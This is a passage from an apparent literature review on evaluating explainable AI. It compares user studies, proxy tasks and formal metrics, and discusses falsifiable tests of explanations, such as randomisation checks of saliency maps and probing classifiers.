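In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-input model were slightly more confident in its predictions, and much better at guessing them, than people who saw the eight-input black box. But they were no better at estimating prices. If the experiment had measured only confidence and guessing, the result would have looked like a clear success.

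Buçinca and colleagues examined this problem in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020). According to Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues concluded that neither users' opinions nor their understanding of how the AI behaves reliably predicts how much an explanation helps a person and an AI work together. One reason is that people trying to predict an AI's output may need different information from people making a decision, and may use it differently. They therefore recommend measuring the performance of the person and the AI together.

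Shymanski and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and performance in their second experiment. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got empty ones and a third got useful ones, such as advice that people with long lifespans should claim later. In the test afterward, the average error was 2.87 years with no explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.52 with useful ones. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The useful group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than the group with no explanations, but the difference in average error between those two groups fell just short of significance.

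People were nevertheless equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were useful or empty. Their other ratings were less clear. People who did well in the test tended to rate the practice session and the explanations' helpfulness more highly, but these ratings didn't reliably distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Questionnaires can show whether people would want to use a system, but they are a poor test of whether its explanations contain useful information.

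Rosenfeld's criticism is therefore strong against satisfaction surveys, fairly strong against simplified tasks, and much weaker against experiments that measure decisions. His contrast between objective metrics and user studies also leaves out objective measurements of people, which Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Writing about agents that learn from rewards, they want researchers to record what people do after reading an explanation as well as what they say about it.

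Their example is a small computer game in which an AI soldier protects farmers from skeletons. A participant could read an explanation of the soldier's behaviour and then pick its next move or its overall goal from a list. The researcher would record how many answers were correct and how long they took. Or the participant could play a farmer alongside the soldier, and the researcher would record how well the team did.

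Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that participants might guess the next move without understanding anything, and that a researcher can't use this test on an explanation that already gives the move away. They also acknowledge that a team can score well without any explanation, so the final score means little without a comparison group. Given what Buçinca and colleagues concluded, the team's score is probably the better evidence for decision support, because picking the next move is a simplified task.

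### How often researchers test with people

Overreliance on user studies is less common than a reader of Rosenfeld might assume. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study.

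Rawal and colleagues give a higher figure of one in seven, citing an earlier review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. The two figures differ partly because a keyword search picks up many papers that don't propose a method, which have less reason to include a user study. Either way, most researchers don't test explanations on people. A third of the papers in the earlier review relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. Rosenfeld's metrics would be a clear improvement for those papers.

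Rosenfeld notes that user studies are relatively hard to run. In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to develop experiment designs that others could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues, who organised the seminar, report that the group wanted researchers to check an explanation's fidelity and stability before testing it on people, which is close to the order Rosenfeld favours. For audits, the group considered the joint performance of people and AI irrelevant and ranked fidelity, stability and the auditor's actual understanding among the most important measures.

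For decision support, they sketched an experiment in which nurses decide which patient should get the one free bed in an intensive care unit. Each nurse first chooses alone and then sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking. A second also sees what would have to change for a different patient to rank higher, and a third sees how much each piece of patient data counted toward the ranking. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the researchers can tell whether an explanation helps nurses reject bad advice or just makes them more likely to follow all of it. At the end, the nurses fill out questionnaires about trust and satisfaction.

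This design avoids most of the faults that Rosenfeld complains about, and it measures the decision that matters. But no group gets an empty explanation, so if both explanations beat the bare ranking by a similar amount, the researchers couldn't be sure that the nurses had gained anything from the explanations' content.

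## Whether the metrics need human validation, and what could refute them

XYZ could compute R, F and S for its transparent tree without showing it to any radiologists. But good scores would matter only if short, stable explanations are easier for radiologists to use. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) discuss when researchers can rely on such scores as part of a taxonomy with three levels of evaluation.

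### The three levels

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. XYZ's radiologists would diagnose scans with and without the explanations, and researchers would count their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but it takes experts' time, which is expensive.

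Human-grounded evaluation keeps the human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this kind of task when they asked participants to guess the apartment prices a model would predict.

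Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal property, rather than human participants, to judge the quality of an explanation. For example, a researcher might show that a new algorithm uses fewer features than competing algorithms. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier work, such as human-grounded experiments, has already validated the type of model or penalty. They say it may also be appropriate when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

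R, F and S are functionally grounded. *Unifying VXAI* sorts today's metrics by seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. R and F measure parsimony, which the review calls a proxy, since only tests with people can establish whether people understand an explanation. The quality closest to S is continuity, which requires similar cases to get similar explanations.

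D doesn't fit any of the seven, because the review excludes scores that compare an explanation's predictions with the correct answers, and D is the difference between two such scores. But D needs no validation with people as a measure of the accuracy XYZ would lose by choosing a transparent model, because XYZ cares about accuracy for its own sake.

Rosenfeld and Richardson welcomed functionally grounded evaluation in 2019 because it can score the interpretation *I* without a user study. They objected that the taxonomy gives no method for quantifying the parts of an explanation. A researcher who knows that a rule count is functionally grounded still doesn't know how to grade fidelity or how much of it to give up for a shorter explanation.

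The objection is fair, but Doshi-Velez and Kim do list the choice of proxies as an open question. They suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method worked on a task, and an algorithm could then look for the underlying factors that make explanations useful. They admit that filling in the table would be expensive. Rosenfeld and Richardson instead propose explicitness and fidelity as the key factors, which is much quicker but rests on argument rather than data.

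The two positions can be close in practice. If XYZ set λ and c through an experiment with radiologists, as Rosenfeld suggests, and then used R to compare trees for the same task, it would meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition. Rosenfeld departs from them by also offering the metrics for use "on their own". If XYZ guessed λ, nobody would have tested its version of R with people. Neither exception would apply, because decision trees are a mature method and asking radiologists to read one is not unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it, so XYZ could claim that its tree is short, but not that radiologists will find it easier to understand.

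### Testing size as a proxy

Sehgal, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their two-question tree with non-expert endoscopists and concluded that it improves the detection of dysplasia. This is good evidence for that tree but weaker evidence for R, because the tree may have helped by asking the right two questions rather than by asking only two. To test the effect of size, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the task the same.

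Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They invented aliens whose tastes in food and reactions to medicine followed made-up rules, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in an alien's circumstances would affect it. The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. The team also varied the length of each line's outcome, how many times a condition appeared, and how many new concepts participants had to learn.

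They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. Among correct answers, the extra time per question was roughly as follows:

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
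| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, extra lines and longer outcomes in only one, and repetition in neither. People also rated longer rule sets as harder to use. But none of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. Removing the people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some mistakes.

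These results only partly support R. Longer explanations probably take more time, which matters to a radiologist with a queue of scans. However, R subtracts its penalty from accuracy, and the experiment found no loss of accuracy to justify that. It also provides no way to convert seconds into a value for λ.

R also misses much of what made the rules hard. People answered about 8 seconds faster in the food setting, and 13 seconds faster in the medicine setting, when the rules spelled out each concept in place instead of defining it on a separate line. The versions with separate definitions averaged three more lines, which at about a second per line explains less than half of the difference. If R counts definitions as rules, it would rate the in-place version as better but greatly understate the advantage. The result also supports Rosenfeld's caution about counting a constructed feature as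 a single one.

Being able to use an explanation is different from finding it convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. To study plausibility, they showed people pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. One rule in each pair was longer than the other, but both covered a similar number of cases. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people.

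The study found no sign that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones. This undermines the assumption that people will accept an explanation more readily because it is short. It doesn't refute R, which would give both rules in a pair the same score because each is a single rule. F would also score them equally, unless one used more features than F's allowance.

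The preference for longer rules might be a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues link it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. A designer who lengthened an explanation to please users might therefore be exploiting an error in their reasoning. This result gives little support for lengthening XYZ's rules, and it is a good reason not to use users' approval as a test of R.

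*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wider range of scores with people's opinions. It studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out sentences as supporting evidence. Seventy-five people each rated 25 answers from one of 15 systems, five of which the researchers built as extreme cases. Most of the computed scores measured how closely a system's answers and evidence matched those chosen by human annotators. Two counted the sentences and words in the explanation.

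Most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together, the two length counts formed a group of their own, with no human ratings in it. This counts against size as a general measure of quality, but only five people rated each system, and they mostly reported how helpful or usable it seemed. Buçinca and colleagues found that such opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions.

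Schuff and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They see an example in the public leaderboard for these systems, where the main score had a moderate positive correlation with human ratings among earlier entries but a weaker and sometimes negative one among later entries. The same could happen with OFEE, which directly optimises size and stability. Even if a study validated those measures today, someone would need to repeat it on the models that OFEE produces.

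Partly for this reason, Schuff and colleagues want to keep human evaluation even after a score has been validated. That is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, and probably too strict for routine work. XYZ could reasonably use R to rule out trees that would take too long to read, but it should test the remaining trees with radiologists before letting R outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

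### What would count as a refutation

To make a claim falsifiable, a researcher states in advance what observation would show it to be wrong. Rosenfeld doesn't use the word "falsifiable" in his 2021 paper, but he shares some complaints with researchers who do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, say the main obstacle to progress in understanding neural networks is a shortage of clear hypotheses that evidence could refute. They also complain about attractive pictures that create a false sense of understanding, methods nobody has properly checked, and a lack of numerical measurement and controlled experiments with people.

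Rosenfeld's metrics are one response to the lack of measurement, and he and Richardson had similar doubts about visualisation. But Leavitt and Morcos's complaint about missing experiments is a reason not to rely on metrics alone, because they want researchers to verify that a method meant to inform people does so. They see no conflict between such verification and better measurement.

They show how to improve a hypothesis, using the example of neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network is too vague to test. A better version predicts that disabling the curve neurons will make the network worse at recognising round objects, and that the most specialised neurons will matter most. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads this information across many neurons, and the result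 that would favour it.

The same approach works for the network that may be reacting to lamp glare instead of nodules. "The proxy tree explains the network" is too vague. But engineers could predict that editing the nodule out of an image will change the network's decision more often than editing out the glare. If the glare turns out to matter more, they were wrong. Other claims about explanations need different tests:

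| Claim | Result that would refute it | Needs participants? |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy agrees with the network on at least 95% of new images | It agrees on only 85% | No |
| The network relies on nodules more than glare | Removing the glare changes more of its decisions | No |
| Doctors can apply the short tree more accurately than the long one | They make as many mistakes with the short tree | Yes |
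| The explanation improves diagnosis | Doctors do no better with it than with an empty explanation | Yes |

Rosenfeld is right that a user study can't establish whether an explanation matches the model, but no calculation on the tree and the network can replace the experiments in the last two rows.

Adebayo and colleagues provided a refutation without human participants in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random values and generated the saliency maps again. They also made maps for networks trained on images with shuffled labels. A map that shows what a network has learned should look very different after either change. According to Leavitt and Morcos, many of the methods produced nearly identical maps. In many cases, the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture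 without access to the network.

Outlines attract people's attention, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected the network. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which they helped only slightly. Given the results of the randomisation test, the maps may have helped so little because they did not reflect the network.

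None of Rosenfeld's four metrics would have detected the problem. A saliency map has no rules for R to count, and D can't assess it either. F could count the highlighted areas, but the count would hardly change if the map didn't. S would give good scores to the faulty methods, because a map that only traces outlines stays much the same when an evaluator resamples the training data. *Unifying VXAI* distinguishes metrics that look only at the explanation from those that alter the model and check whether the explanation changes. Rosenfeld's set has none of the second kind, but a randomisation test would be easy to add.

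### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Randomisation has since exposed similar problems in other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to find brain activity related to emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

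The paper describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, whose parameters were set at random. The network had learned nothing, yet a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Someone who ran only this analysis might have concluded that the network understood sentiment.

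As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and accepting a finding only if the real network clearly beats them. With *B* copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (*B* + 1), so twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 (1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048). The paper's framework excludes studies of what people understand, which fits the division in the table above.

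Passing such a test is still weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. The paper cites research on circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour, in which many incompatible candidates remained after researchers had selected for both fidelity and minimal size. This is a problem for any method that chooses explanations by trading fidelity against simplicity. For example, XYZ could find two proxy trees with the same scores and the same agreement with its black box, but with different reasons for the diagnosis. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

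More varied tests can sometimes distinguish between competing explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose a single neuron controls this choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, so they need sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't.

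Lee and colleagues want claims about how a model works to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They acknowledge that many current methods fall short. For example, changing the same internal feature can have different effects on similar inputs. Their standard of reproducibility is also stricter than S, because they expect an explanation to hold for unfamiliar inputs too, such as sentences about female doctors.

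Engineers could test the glare explanation for the endoscopy network by collecting images of healthy tissue with strong glare and images of nodules without any. If the network relies on glare, it should classify the healthy tissue as diseased and miss the nodules. If it classifies both sets correctly, the engineers should reject the explanation, however short and stable it is.
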